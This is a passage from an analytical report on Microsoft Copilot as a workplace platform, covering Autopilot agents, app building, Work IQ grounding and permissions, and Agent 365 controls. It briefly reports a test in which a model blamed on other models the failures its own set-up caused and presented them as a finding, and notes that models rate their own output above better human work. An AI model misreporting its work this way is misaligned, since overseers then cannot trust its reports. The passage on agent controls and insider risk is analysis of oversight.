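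Without Copilot, Dana would have searched Outlook, opened the spreadsheet, gone through the meeting record in Teams, written the letter in Word and returned to Outlook to send it. Cowork does most of the gathering and some of the writing, but Dana still has to check the result. If that means opening all three sources to be sure of the price, much of the benefit is gone. Citations would help, because a link from the price to the right moment in the meeting would shorten the check. Microsoft added citations to Copilot in Word in September, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot September 2026 updates* (2026).

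Dana can start the renewal in Copilot, but she will spend a good part of the day in other apps. The customer's reply will arrive in Outlook, and the next meeting will be in Teams.

### The case against one more app

Early reaction among close followers of Microsoft was weary. On the day of the September announcement, Hardawar (2026), in *Microsoft's Copilot app adds Office, natural coding and automation*, called the redesign "another facelift". Microsoft had already redesigned the app once that year, and it changed the navigation in Home again in October.

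Office Watch, an independent site that has covered Microsoft Office since 1996, complained that some of September's changes would appear without warning. The Copilot panel looked different in Teams and Outlook, and Copilot Search was replacing the familiar search box in SharePoint and OneDrive, where many companies keep their files. Even when the new version is better, people lose time finding everything again.

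After Ignite, Office Watch accepted that Home and Office in Copilot had arrived, but told readers that "for most Microsoft 365 users, very little changes this week". Its *Microsoft Ignite 2026: only 76 of 215 new features are ready today* (2026) advised them to "Believe Copilot when you see it". These criticisms are good evidence that the steady stream of changes irritates people, but weaker evidence about Home itself, because none of the critics timed a real job in both the new app and the old ones.

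Microsoft's own evidence is much more favourable. The company reported at Ignite that nearly 80 per cent of the Fortune 500 were using Cowork, and that engagement was approaching that of Teams and Outlook. The first figure counts companies, regardless of how many people in each use Cowork. The comparison with Outlook is more relevant to the premise because it concerns habit, but Microsoft gave no number for it. It also doesn't show whether people open Copilot first or go to it from Outlook when they have a big job.

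A more basic objection is that another app adds to the clutter it is meant to reduce. An employee who wanted Copilot to improve a Word document in November could use the panel in Word, Chat in the Copilot app, Cowork or, until Microsoft retires it, the Word agent. Home has a similar problem, since Frontier customers might find suggestions about what to do next in Today, under the Cowork text box and in Workspaces, the shared spaces for teams. Each of these may be useful, but employees have to learn how they differ.

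Microsoft says using AI should get simpler "without making you choose from a growing list of tools". People type into one box, and Auto picks the model and recommends Cowork when a job needs it. A file is also the same file whether someone opens it in Copilot or in Word, so choosing the wrong one matters little. The retirement of the three Office agents suggests that Microsoft is willing to remove duplicates as well as add features.

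This is a good answer for documents but a less convincing one for messages and meetings, which take up much of an office day and still happen in Outlook and Teams. The Today feature could bring them together, but hardly anyone has it yet.

Home also has to compete with Copilot inside the ordinary programs, which has improved a great deal. In April Microsoft made Copilot's ability to take several steps on its own in Word, Excel and PowerPoint generally available, according to its announcement, *Copilot’s agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available*. Satisfaction rose by 21 per cent in Word, 65 per cent in Excel and 25 per cent in PowerPoint, according to company figures in Technology Record's *Copilot’s agentic capabilities now generally available across Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint*. An accountant who spends the day in Excel can get much of the benefit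 without opening Home. Home has more to offer people like Dana, whose work draws on several programs at once.

So the first premise holds for some jobs, but there is little sign yet that it holds for the whole working day. Microsoft seems to be allowing for this by putting Today in Outlook as well as Copilot, so that it can help people who never change their habits. That is sensible, but the better Today works in Outlook, the less reason those people will have to start the day in Copilot.

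## Long-running agents, app building and shared workspaces

Chat and Cowork mostly work after someone opens Copilot and makes a request, so people who start the day in Outlook out of habit get little from them. Autopilot can begin work by itself, and Code lets employees make apps that keep running after the conversation ends. Autopilot and Code give Copilot programs of its own, which the second premise of Nadella's pitch requires. The premise also requires them to work well enough that people don't have to redo the results.

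### Autopilot and its origin in Scout

In June 2026, Microsoft launched Scout as the first of a category of agents it called "Autopilots". Microsoft (2026) defined these as agents that are always on, work autonomously and have their own identity. In September, the company dropped the name Scout and gave the product the category's name.

TechSpot reported in June that Microsoft had confirmed it built Scout on OpenClaw, the free program that Nadella had said in March the company could not release itself. According to A Guide to Cloud, a site for IT practitioners, Microsoft added identity, governance, data protection, device management and a connection to Teams. It is less clear how much of OpenClaw remains in the September version. Constantin, citing the news site GeekWire, wrote only that Autopilot grew out of Microsoft's experiments with OpenClaw.

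An agent of this kind consists mainly of a language model, which chooses each action, and an ordinary program around it, called a harness, which carries the action out. The harness sends the model the goal, some notes and a list of tools. The model returns an action, such as searching a mailbox for a customer's name. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model signals that the job is finished or the harness stops it.

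A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness must also provide memory by saving notes and loading the relevant ones later. In its account of building Scout, Microsoft groups OpenClaw with the coding agents Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI as harnesses with memory. Scout also used Work IQ to learn its user's goals and daily patterns, so it could act without constant prompts. But saved notes can preserve mistakes, so an agent that records the wrong discount in March may still quote it in May.

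The user gives Autopilot a name, a role and a goal. Autopilot has its own identity, separate from the user's. Scout's was an account in Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service, so a company could give the agent less access than its user had. *New Copilot* (Quickenden, 2026), a blog post about the September launch, lists a computer alongside the usual identity, memory and workspace. Scout worked partly on the user's own desktop, but Autopilot runs in the cloud, so it can keep working when the user's laptop is closed.

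Colleagues can start the agent by mentioning it by name in Teams, Outlook or a document, as they would a person. According to Millward, it can also watch a Teams channel, follow up on unanswered threads, run recurring work and return to a project later without a prompt. TechSpot adds that it can schedule meetings and chase contacts.

Suppose Dana, the account manager with the contract renewal, gives an Autopilot the goal of stopping her customer's missed evening visits. On Monday a supervisor writes in the Teams channel that a cleaner is ill, and the Autopilot asks who will cover. Nobody has answered by Tuesday, so it asks again and alerts Dana. Three weeks later it uses its notes to list the month's missed visits for her renewal meeting. Dana could have done each task in a few minutes, but she would have had to remember them all.

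Now suppose the customer emails to ask for £300 back. Whether Autopilot must ask Dana before it replies depends largely on how her company has set it up. According to Microsoft's June announcement, Autopilots work within the permissions and policies that users and their organisations set, which can include Agent 365's approval rules. But permission to send email covers both a harmless reminder and a promise to refund £300. Unless the company has a rule about refunds, the model itself has to recognise that promising one is different from sending a reminder.

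Constantin quotes Jacob Andreou, who runs the Copilot experience, as saying that the "hallmark of an amazing, long-running agent is autonomy and flexibility" and that the same qualities make such agents "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin".

Autopilot's mechanics fit the operating-system comparison well. Windows has long run programs in the background, such as a backup program that can start at two in the morning, save its progress and resume after a restart. Autopilot also responds to events, saves its state and resumes. However, the backup program follows the same instructions every night, while Autopilot decides what to do each time it runs. A month of reliable operation is therefore weaker evidence about the next month for Autopilot than for the backup program.

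### From a request to a working app

Code is for people who know what they need but can't program. It can make desktop widgets that stay on the screen, interactive dashboards, automated workflows or internal apps that run in the cloud. Microsoft thinks building such tools will become an ordinary office skill, and Spataro compared learning to do it to "writing a memo or modeling a budget".

Copilot could make small apps before Code existed. In an April support page, Microsoft explains how to create and preview working code in Copilot Pages, then hand the project to App Builder for more advanced features. Cowork and Copilot Studio can build apps too. In its notice to administrators about those two products, Microsoft says employees create a first draft through conversation, refine, preview and test it, then publish and share it. The app can use company data through connectors the employer allows.

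A good description covers more than the app's appearance. Constellation Research's *Microsoft adds native app building to Copilot Studio* lists the desired business outcome, the users, the data and the actions the app should take. Someone in HR might ask for a holiday tracker where staff request days off, managers approve them and nobody can see another team's requests. The last rule is the easiest to forget, and the app may look perfect without it.

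The technology that Code shares with GitHub Copilot has had years of use by professional programmers. When it launched a new desktop app in June, GitHub (2026) said the same agent capabilities now worked in the terminal, in the cloud and in developers' own tools. Microsoft has since opened the GitHub Copilot harness to agents made in Copilot Studio, where it coordinates models, supports memory and can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, according to Collab365's *Microsoft opens GitHub Copilot harness for Copilot Studio agents*. Several Microsoft products therefore share one harness, which is probably the most system-like thing about them, because an improvement to it can reach them all.

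Programmers can also catch the engine's mistakes by reading the code, and GitHub gives them one command for a security review and another that has models from several families criticise the work. Developers can inspect and correct an app's code in Copilot Studio too. An HR manager using Code, however, will mostly judge the holiday tracker by clicking around in it, which will reveal a broken button but may not reveal that everyone can see a team's requests.

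### Hosting the result

Copilot Managed Runtime gives apps made in Code, Cowork and Copilot Studio somewhere to run after their maker closes Copilot. It handles sign-in through Entra and connects the app to Work IQ, so the maker doesn't have to arrange access to company data separately. It also records each version of the app with Git, the system most programmers use to track changes, so a company can see what changed and return to an earlier version.

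For decades, many departments have depended on spreadsheets full of macros written by employees who have since left. A hosted app with a recorded history is much easier for a company to take over.

Easy hosting also means more apps. Constellation Research notes that companies worry about sprawl, budgets and returns, and that Microsoft charges by use both for building an app and for running it. If 30 people each make a slightly different holiday tracker, the company has 30 apps to maintain and pay for. Windows users can also install programs they don't need, but unused programs on a PC rarely add to a monthly bill.

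Managed Runtime supports the operating-system label better than Code does, because many products can write an app from a description, but fewer can also host it where the employer already keeps its accounts and files. Managed Runtime was generally available by the time of the keynote, slightly ahead of Code.

### Workspaces and the "multiplayer" form

In the Copilot products described so far, a conversation usually belongs to one person. Colleagues can edit the resulting Word file together, but they don't share the requests that produced it. Workspaces, which teams share, are meant to change this. Nadella calls this form of Copilot "multiplayer", a term from video games.

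Shared workspaces address a weakness of personal assistants. If five people are preparing a product launch and each asks their own Copilot for a plan, they can end up with five plans based on different files. In a shared workspace, they could give the background once and work from one plan. An agent could also take requests from anyone on the team and pass work between members.

Sharing Copilot creates problems that a personal assistant avoids. The finance manager on the launch team may have access to salaries that the designer isn't allowed to see. If Copilot answers with the finance manager's access, it could reveal the salaries to everyone in the space. If it uses only what all five people can see, it may miss the budget. Two members can also give an agent conflicting instructions, so it needs a rule for deciding whose to follow.

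Workspaces matter less to the second premise than Autopilot or Managed Runtime, since a shared space doesn't run anything by itself. They could still do a lot to make using Copilot a habit, because it is harder for one person to ignore Copilot and work in Outlook once the rest of the team keeps its plan in a workspace.

### Salesforce, Dynamics 365 and outside developers

An operating system also runs other companies' programs. Copilot mostly connects to them through plugins, including the ones for sales, finance and other teams that Spataro announced at Ignite. Microsoft planned a single registry where a company could find plugins from Microsoft, Microsoft's partners and the company's own developers.

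Dynamics 365 is Microsoft's software for managing sales, customer service and finance. Its connection to Copilot is the simpler case because Microsoft controls both products. Through Work IQ, Copilot can retrieve deal histories and support tickets from Dynamics 365 without the user having to change programs. A salesperson could ask in one conversation what a customer bought last year and whether any complaints are still open.

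The Salesforce plugin is a better test of the pitch. Salesforce sells the best-known alternative to Dynamics 365, and it also wants Slack to be the place where people work. Its customers will find Copilot more useful if it can reach their sales records. But the plugin doesn't make Salesforce a program that runs on Copilot. Salesforce's software stays on its own servers, and people can still open it directly or connect to it through other companies' assistants.

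Developers who build specifically for Copilot can also make an interactive component, such as a form for approving an expense claim, that appears inside Copilot, so the user doesn't have to visit another website. Microsoft (2026) recommends this for approvals, updates and submissions, where people should see the relevant data and the consequences before anything happens. The developer writes the component, and Microsoft 365 handles hosting, security and governance.

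That is a typical platform bargain, like the one Windows offered when it took over printing. But Microsoft advertises that the components use open web standards instead of a proprietary system, which makes them easier to write and should also make much of the work easier to reuse in a rival's product. Windows was powerful partly because moving a program to another system was expensive.

Developers can also build whole agents in Copilot Studio. Since July, Microsoft has automatically given each new agent its own Entra identity. Agents can connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that many AI products use, and they can operate ordinary desktop programs and browsers on a PC in Microsoft's cloud. Operating a program this way is slower and more fragile than using a plugin, but it lets agents work with software that is unlikely ever to get one, such as an old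 accounts program.

Microsoft has built most of what Copilot needs to run agents and apps. Copilot can start them, host them, give them identities and connect them to other software. The evidence is more mixed on whether people can rely on the work they produce.

### How well AI models finish delegated work

By early December 2026, no independent trial of Autopilot or Cowork had appeared. This is unsurprising for Autopilot, because even Frontier customers only began to receive it on 17 November. Scout's June preview was also hard to join, because a company had to enter the Frontier programme, set a device policy, complete a form and give each tester a GitHub Copilot licence. The lack of trials is more noticeable for Cowork, which had been generally available since June.

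The nearest useful evidence comes from tests of the models themselves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has been testing whether models can do its own staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

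In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch graded the models' work on the criteria it would use for an employee's. A score of 100 per cent would mean that it was fine to automate the task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led, each averaging 65 per cent. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that this doesn't mean the models were 65 per cent of the way to replacing anyone, because the criteria the models met may have been the easy ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

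In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a length limit on other models' answers, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused them. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, but it crammed in so much that the chart was hard to read.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a new round of Epoch's tests, published on the day of Nadella's keynote. Epoch again tested six models, and none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas,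 keep their first attempt and miss the main findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people.

Copilot offers both of those models, so the results apply to the best models a Copilot customer could choose at the time. Employees who leave the choice to Auto may get a cheaper model for some tasks.

Like Autopilot, the models in Epoch's test had their own accounts and workspaces and worked alone. Their test was harder, though, because an Autopilot can ask its user a question, accept corrections and try again, and it can use Work IQ to find background that a new employee wouldn't have. Much of what Microsoft proposes for Autopilot, such as chasing late replies, is also far easier than designing a research project, so a low score on Epoch's test doesn't show that Autopilot will fail at those tasks.

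Models' preference for their own work is more worrying in a long-running agent. Cowork's user normally sees the result soon after asking for it, but an Autopilot may rate a piece of its own work as good enough and then build on it for weeks. If models judge their own output poorly, someone else has to check the intermediate steps, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

Small errors also add up over a long job. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it has about a 61 per cent chance of completing 50 steps without one. At 99.9 per cent, the chance rises to about 95 per cent. Real agents catch some of their mistakes, so these figures are too pessimistic as a forecast, but they show why an agent that does excellent work for ten minutes may still need supervision over three weeks.

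GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November, ranks the same models differently. It has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering, and describes Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. Fable was well ahead on Epoch's tasks. The disagreement supports Microsoft's argument that customers shouldn't have to commit to one laboratory. It also makes it harder for Auto to choose a model, because the best one depends so much on the work.

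Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work and had early access to Fable 5.2, is more enthusiastic. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) says the model is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He still finds important areas where it falls well behind people, but says these gaps are no longer about simple errors or made-up facts. That is real progress, but it makes checking harder, because most people can spot a wrong date, while it takes some expertise to notice that a sound-looking plan has missed the point.

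AI agents have also improved quickly at paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index gives them real projects, from architecture and video to data analysis and web apps, and human judges compare the results with a professional's. When the index began, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. More than four in five projects still fell below the standard a client would accept, but many of those involve 3D models or animation, which few Copilot users would ask for.

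Across this evidence, the kind of task matters as much as the model. Hong and colleagues found that the leading models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that calls for judgement. Epoch removed basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This suggests starting Autopilot on recurring jobs whose results are easy to check. Dana could reasonably let it list the missed visits every month, but she should still write the reply about the £300 herself.

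## The company data Copilot draws on

Dana's renewal letter could quote £800 too much because Cowork missed one remark in a Teams meeting. A more capable model wouldn't prevent that mistake without access to the remark. The third premise of Nadella's pitch is that Copilot gets such material more reliably than a rival would, because Microsoft already stores the organisation's emails, meetings and files.

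### Grounding

A language model's training text doesn't include Dana's inbox. If she asks about the renewal and the model has no other information, it can only guess or give general advice. Grounding means giving the model relevant documents before it answers. A search program looks for them and copies the useful passages into the model's input beside the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages, and the program searches again for the next question.

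The answer therefore depends heavily on the search. If the search returns the pricing spreadsheet but not the meeting, the model will wrongly apply the standard 5 per cent rise and explain it clearly. Sending the model everything isn't practical, because it can process only a limited amount of text at once and more text costs more money.

### How Work IQ finds and passes on material

Work IQ is the service that grounds Copilot's answers in a company's data. Microsoft (2025) announced it at Ignite in November 2025, though Copilot could already search a company's files. Aisha Hasan, a product manager in Microsoft's internal IT organisation, told the company's blog that Work IQ was "not really a brand-new capability" and that it differed by adding a layer of context. Helm (2026), in *Work IQ Models Work for Microsoft 365 Copilot*, similarly called it the latest service to analyse customers'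 Microsoft 365 data for patterns of work.

*A closer look at Work IQ* (Patton, 2026) divides the service into three layers: data, context, and skills and tools. The data layer holds emails, files, meetings and chats, along with records of who worked with whom and when.

Before anyone asks a question, Microsoft builds a semantic index, which lets Copilot search by meaning as well as by keyword. As Petri's *Microsoft and AI* explains, such an index stores items as points in a space with many dimensions, where related items lie close together. The search turns a question into a point in the same space and looks for the items nearest to it. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, someone wants an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work. The search also covers words such as "elated" and "amazed", so it can find the email even if the colleague never wrote "praise".

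For Dana, this means a search for "discount" could find her director saying "we can hold it at three per cent", but only if Teams transcribed the meeting. Otherwise there is no text to search.

The index has two levels. According to Copilot Consulting, one covers a person's own mailbox, OneDrive and chats, and the other covers shared locations such as SharePoint sites and Teams channels.

The context layer adds information about people, such as their skills, their main projects and how often they work together. It also includes Copilot's memory. Users create some memories, for example by asking Copilot to keep its answers short, and Copilot infers others from past chats. If Dana asks about "the renewal" without naming the customer, this layer should help Copilot work out which customer she means.

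Skills are written instructions for particular jobs, such as scheduling a meeting, and tools carry the jobs out. Microsoft also offers the tools to outside developers, so its developer documentation describes the search in some detail. *Work IQ* (Pialorsi, 2026) describes a tool called `retrieve`, which takes a question in ordinary language and searches email, files, meetings, Teams messages, people and connected outside sources. A developer can narrow the search to a single SharePoint site or mail folder.

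The tool then returns text with citations for the model to read, and a separate record for each item it found. The record can include a link to the original and the sensitivity label the company gave it, such as "confidential." Because each citation matches a record, an app can link the price in Dana's letter to the meeting where her director offered it.

### Permissions

Work IQ runs every request on behalf of a particular user and reaches only what that user may see, according to Microsoft's *Work IQ* (2026). If the finance director has a private folder, Dana's searches won't return its contents, even though the folder is in the same tenant.

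The check happens outside the language model. Microsoft's *What's new in Work IQ at Ignite 2026* (2026) calls this a fundamental requirement. It is a sensible one because a clever or malicious message can sometimes make a model ignore its instructions, but it can't change how an ordinary program compares a user's name with a list.

Administrators can also set a company-wide limit on what agents can do, such as letting them read, create and update content but never delete it. The policy for a single agent can be stricter than that limit but not looser. For agents registered in Agent 365, Work IQ checks the policy at every request, so a sales agent can reach sales data but not HR data.

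### What Microsoft's figures measure

Microsoft most often quotes figures about size, such as the 19.5 exabytes held in Microsoft 365 and the 90 billion emails a week. Divided among roughly 450 million commercial seats, the totals come to about 43 gigabytes a seat, with 200 emails, 33 Teams messages and 22 files a week. These averages are rough because the totals may cover other accounts too, and an email between two colleagues may count twice.

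The totals show that a great deal of office work passes through Microsoft's services, far more than anyone could read, so selection matters. They are not evidence that Copilot selects well. Copilot also searches only the customer's own tenant, so no customer can draw on all 19.5 exabytes. A more relevant figure, which A Guide to Cloud attributes to Microsoft, is that the average Fortune 500 company has more than 600 terabytes in its tenant. Some of that is bound to be old drafts and duplicates, which make the right file harder to find.

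Spataro says that access to the data "isn't enough" and that Work IQ solves the problem of choosing what matters. He wrote at Ignite that the result is "accurate, efficient answers that traditional APIs can't match". An API (application programming interface) is a set of commands that one program uses to get data or services from another. The traditional API for Microsoft 365 is Microsoft Graph, which returns emails, files and calendar entries more or less as they are. Spataro's post gives no measurement to support the comparison.

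Claims have circulated since June that Work IQ is twice as fast as older methods and uses 80 per cent fewer tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies use to measure and charge for what a model reads and writes. Enterprise DNA, a training company, told developers to pay attention to both figures. A Guide to Cloud traces them to Microsoft's internal tests, which compared Work IQ with direct use of Graph. The token figure comes from coding harnesses, so it may not apply to someone preparing a contract.

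A large saving in tokens is plausible. Microsoft's *Announcing the new Work IQ APIs* (2026) explains that specialised models inside Work IQ read the raw material and pass on a shorter version. The service also removes long message and file identifiers that a model doesn't need. But Work IQ is then doing some of the reading, and Microsoft charges for outside agents to use it, so a customer whose agent reads 80 per cent fewer tokens is unlikely to see its bill fall by as much.

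In October, a Microsoft employee published a more detailed test, *Hypercharging Work IQ with Decision APIs* (2026), as a personal experiment with no official standing. It compares three Work IQ tools. The `ask` tool gives the whole question to Copilot and returns a finished answer, `retrieve` searches and returns evidence, and `fetch` reads a single known record. The test reports that looking up the name of the employee's manager took at least 20 seconds with `ask` and 1.3 seconds with `fetch`, and that both gave the same answer. Over 13 questions, the median time was 22.3 seconds with `ask` alone and 5.6 seconds when a small model first chose the best tool.

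Thirteen questions from one person's account are limited evidence. Still, `fetch` works in the style of Microsoft Graph, so the traditional method gave the same answer much faster for a simple fact. If Work IQ has an advantage, it should appear in harder questions, such as what the company has promised Dana's customer over the past year.

None of these numbers measures Copilot's accuracy against a rival's. A fair test would give Copilot and another company's agent the same mailbox, the same model and a hundred questions with known answers, then count how many each got right. No one seems to have published such a test, although Microsoft has good reason to run one.

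### Microsoft IQ and its four parts

Better email search can't settle every question. Nopanen (2026), in *Models Are Everywhere. Your Context Isn't*, imagines a meeting where the sales director reports revenue of 14.2 million, finance has 13.6 million, and a regional manager has a third figure from a spreadsheet. The company's AI agent then confidently gives a fourth. All of these figures may be in the company's files, but the company has no single agreed definition of revenue.

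Microsoft IQ combines Work IQ with three services that supply other kinds of knowledge. The table shows what each part does, according to Microsoft, and gives an example of how it might help with Dana's renewal.

| Part | What it supplies | What Dana might need from it |
|---|---|---|
| Work IQ | Emails, meetings, chats, files and working relationships | The customer's complaints and the director's offer |
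| Fabric IQ | Shared definitions and measures from the company's business data | How the company calculates the profit on a contract |
| Foundry IQ | Policies and other reference knowledge from several systems | Who has to approve a discount |
| Web IQ | Current web pages, news, images and videos | A competing cleaning company's advertised prices |

An agent can use several parts of Microsoft IQ for one job. It could find the 3 per cent offer with Work IQ, then use Foundry IQ to check whether the director had the authority to make it. But a company has to get its definitions and policies right first, because buying Microsoft IQ won't settle, for example, a disagreement between sales and finance over what counts as revenue.

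More than 350 connectors link Microsoft IQ to other companies' software. A conventional connector copies outside content into the customer's tenant, where the semantic index covers it. Microsoft's documentation also describes federated connectors, which leave data in place and read it live through the Model Context Protocol. Copying allows search by meaning, but the copy can become outdated. Live reading suits data that changes quickly, as well as sensitive data that the company may not want in the index.

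Copilot has so many connectors because Microsoft doesn't hold all of a company's data. If Dana's company keeps its customer records in Salesforce, Copilot needs a connection to reach them, just as ChatGPT or Claude would. Microsoft's advantage is greatest for emails, meetings and office files, and much smaller for sales records, payroll or warehouse software.

### What was new in November

Constantin's report on Ignite 2026 called Microsoft IQ "a new platform", but Endicott's *Agents are only as good as the context we give them* had already described it as one of the announcements at Build in June. Part of the idea appeared even earlier, in Technology Record's *Microsoft sets a new IQ standard for organisations at Ignite*, which covered the 2025 conference and presented Work IQ, Fabric IQ and Foundry IQ as one "unified intelligence layer" called IQ.

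Web IQ came later than the other three, but the name Microsoft IQ and all four parts predate Ignite. Microsoft's documentation listed the four together under that name by June, and Nopanen described the same four on 5 November, twelve days before the keynote.

The core of Microsoft IQ became generally available without a separate subscription, according to Hinchcliffe (2026) in *Microsoft Wants to Run the Agentic Enterprise*. 日本時事新聞's *マイクロソフト、AIエージェント基盤「Microsoft IQ」を一般提供 Ignite 2026* (2026) adds that Microsoft opened Web IQ to all Azure customers and lowered its price. Frontier customers also got business plugins, which let a team add its own guidance to the company's general guidance. A legal department, for instance, could add rules about which contract clauses need a senior lawyer.

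Microsoft also changed its description of the product, from an "enterprise intelligence layer" in the summer to a platform for managing a company's context in *Introducing the new Microsoft IQ* (Kesselman, 2026). The word "new" in that title is accurate if it means a new release, but the product dates from June.

### Files that too many people can open

Suppose someone in HR saved a salary spreadsheet in SharePoint two years ago and accidentally shared it with the whole company. No harm came of it because nobody knew the file was there. Then an employee asks Copilot what account managers at the company usually earn, and Copilot answers with a citation to the spreadsheet. The employee can now see her colleagues' pay, even though Copilot followed the file's permissions.

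IT departments call this problem oversharing. Search by meaning makes it worse because people can find a file without knowing its name or the words in it. Directions on Microsoft (2025) lists this as an advantage of Copilot Search, and it usually is, but the search works equally well on files that people were never supposed to see.

The usual reply is that the permissions are at fault. As Copilot Consulting points out, the index creates no new access and mostly returns what an employee could already have found through the company's search, only faster and in more places. A company with a salary file open to all employees had a security problem before it bought Copilot. But in practice the file's obscurity was protecting it, and Copilot removes that protection as soon as the company switches it on.

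Microsoft offers several ways to limit exposure when permissions are too broad. Restricted SharePoint Search confines organisation-wide search and Copilot mainly to a list of approved sites. Orchestry, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, recommends it only as a temporary measure while a company corrects its permissions. Restricted Content Discovery hides individual sites from Copilot and organisation-wide search, but anyone with permission can still open them directly. Copilot Search also has a "Who can see this?" option on most files, so employees can correct their own sharing mistakes.

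The first two measures hide files from Copilot without fixing their permissions. They also weaken the third premise, since Copilot can't use files it can't see. A cautious company may hide its HR, legal and finance files, and then find that Copilot gives poor answers about budgets. The permanent solution is for the customer to review years of sharing decisions, which is slow work.

Oversharing isn't much of a reason to choose another assistant, however, because a rival's agent with the same access to the same files can find the same salary spreadsheet.

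### Rivals with access to the same mailbox

Patton wrote in March that Work IQ made Copilot faster, more accurate and more secure than "model companies that are built on connectors alone". Later that month, Redmond (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Enterprise Apps Grab Some Work IQ* that ChatGPT, made by one of those companies, could already read SharePoint files, Exchange email and calendars, and Teams conversations. It needed an administrator's approval and could read only what the signed-in user had access to.

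Copilot still had an advantage at that point. Office 365 for IT Pros' article of the same title (2026) said that Copilot could use the full range of Graph APIs to work out what was important to a user, while ChatGPT had to add its own intelligence to a narrower set of data. The article added that OpenAI was making progress.

Microsoft then reduced this advantage. In January, Helm had written that most uses of Work IQ would require a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. From 16 June, outside agents could use it without one and pay according to use. Developers can request either the answer Copilot would give or only the material it would have used, so that another model can write the answer. At Ignite, Microsoft also announced a Work IQ plugin for the Business and Enterprise versions of ChatGPT. With it, Dana could ask ChatGPT to draft a renewal proposal from her Outlook emails, Teams conversations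 and SharePoint files, and Microsoft's service would search them.

A competitor's agent can get much of the same context from Work IQ as Microsoft's agents, but at a price Microsoft sets. A Copilot licence covers Work IQ inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, whereas Microsoft charges custom and outside agents for each use. That gives Copilot an advantage in cost and convenience, which Microsoft could widen by raising the price.

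The third premise is therefore stronger for Microsoft than for the Copilot app. Microsoft holds the data, and a rival would have to do a lot of work to copy its index and permission checks. But a company can now get much of the benefit without its employees opening Copilot. Under the charges Microsoft announced in June, it can still earn money when they prefer another company's agent, much as it earned money from Windows when a customer bought a rival's word processor. In that business sense, Work IQ, which most employees will never see, is closer to an operating system than Copilot, the app Nadella described as one.

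## Controls on agents and the November outage

The fourth premise of Nadella's pitch is that organisations can trust the layer they work through. For that to hold, a company that lets agents search its mailboxes through Work IQ needs those agents to stay within the limits it sets, and it needs Microsoft's service to be running when people have work to do. Microsoft presented many new controls on agents at Ignite, but less than a week earlier, much of Microsoft 365 had been down for almost a day.

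### How Agent 365 controls an agent

Agent 365 lets IT departments manage agents in many of the ways they already manage employees' accounts. One example of an agent is Dana's Autopilot, which watches for missed cleaning visits.

Her company first has to know that the agent exists. Agent 365 keeps a registry of the company's agents that shows who is responsible for each one. Agents made with Microsoft's own tools are easy to include, but the company may have to register agents it built elsewhere. Microsoft also wants the registry to find "shadow agents", which employees run without telling the IT department.

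The agent's separate Entra identity helps the company trace what the agent does. If the agent used Dana's login and a customer later received an odd email, the company couldn't easily tell whether Dana or the agent had sent it. Entra can also block the agent from signing in if its account seems compromised.

The company then sets limits. Dana's Autopilot might be allowed to read the Teams channel for her contracts and message her colleagues, but need a person's approval before writing to a customer. It would have no access to payroll. The model itself doesn't enforce these limits, just as it doesn't enforce Work IQ's permission checks.

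Purview, Microsoft's software for labelling, retaining and auditing company data, records what the agent does. If a customer complains, an auditor can look up which files the agent opened. Defender, the security software, monitors for signs of an attack.

An administrator who sees something wrong can block the agent, which cuts it off from the company's data. Blocking prevents further damage but can't unsend an email that promised a customer £300. Approval rules therefore matter most for actions that nobody can undo.

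Most of these controls are sensible and have worked for human accounts for years. But the customer still has to choose each agent's limits, read the records and notice when an agent no longer has an owner. Companies that shared their SharePoint files too widely may be no more careful with agents.

Agent 365 already manages 50 million agents, Constantin reported from Ignite, or about one for every nine commercial Microsoft 365 seats. The figure does not separate busy agents from idle ones and abandoned experiments. A good registry should include the idle ones, since an abandoned agent with a working login is a security risk. The total therefore shows roughly how much companies have to supervise, but not how well they supervise it or how much work the agents do. Microsoft also added reports on what agents cost, which Nadella compared to resource-planning software.

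### Nadella on trusting AI

Nadella had made trust one of his three commitments at Ignite, but his answer to how anyone can trust such powerful technology was "by definition, you can't".

The two positions are consistent if people trust the controls around a model rather than the model itself. Similarly, a bank manager may think highly of a cashier and still require a second signature on a large payment, because the rule has to work even when the manager has misjudged someone.

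Nadella had made a similar argument in October. According to The Next Web, he said companies should treat an advanced AI model like any powerful insider, who might make a mistake or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. Security teams use "insider risk" for the danger from people who have legitimate access, such as an employee who can open the finance folder without breaking in.

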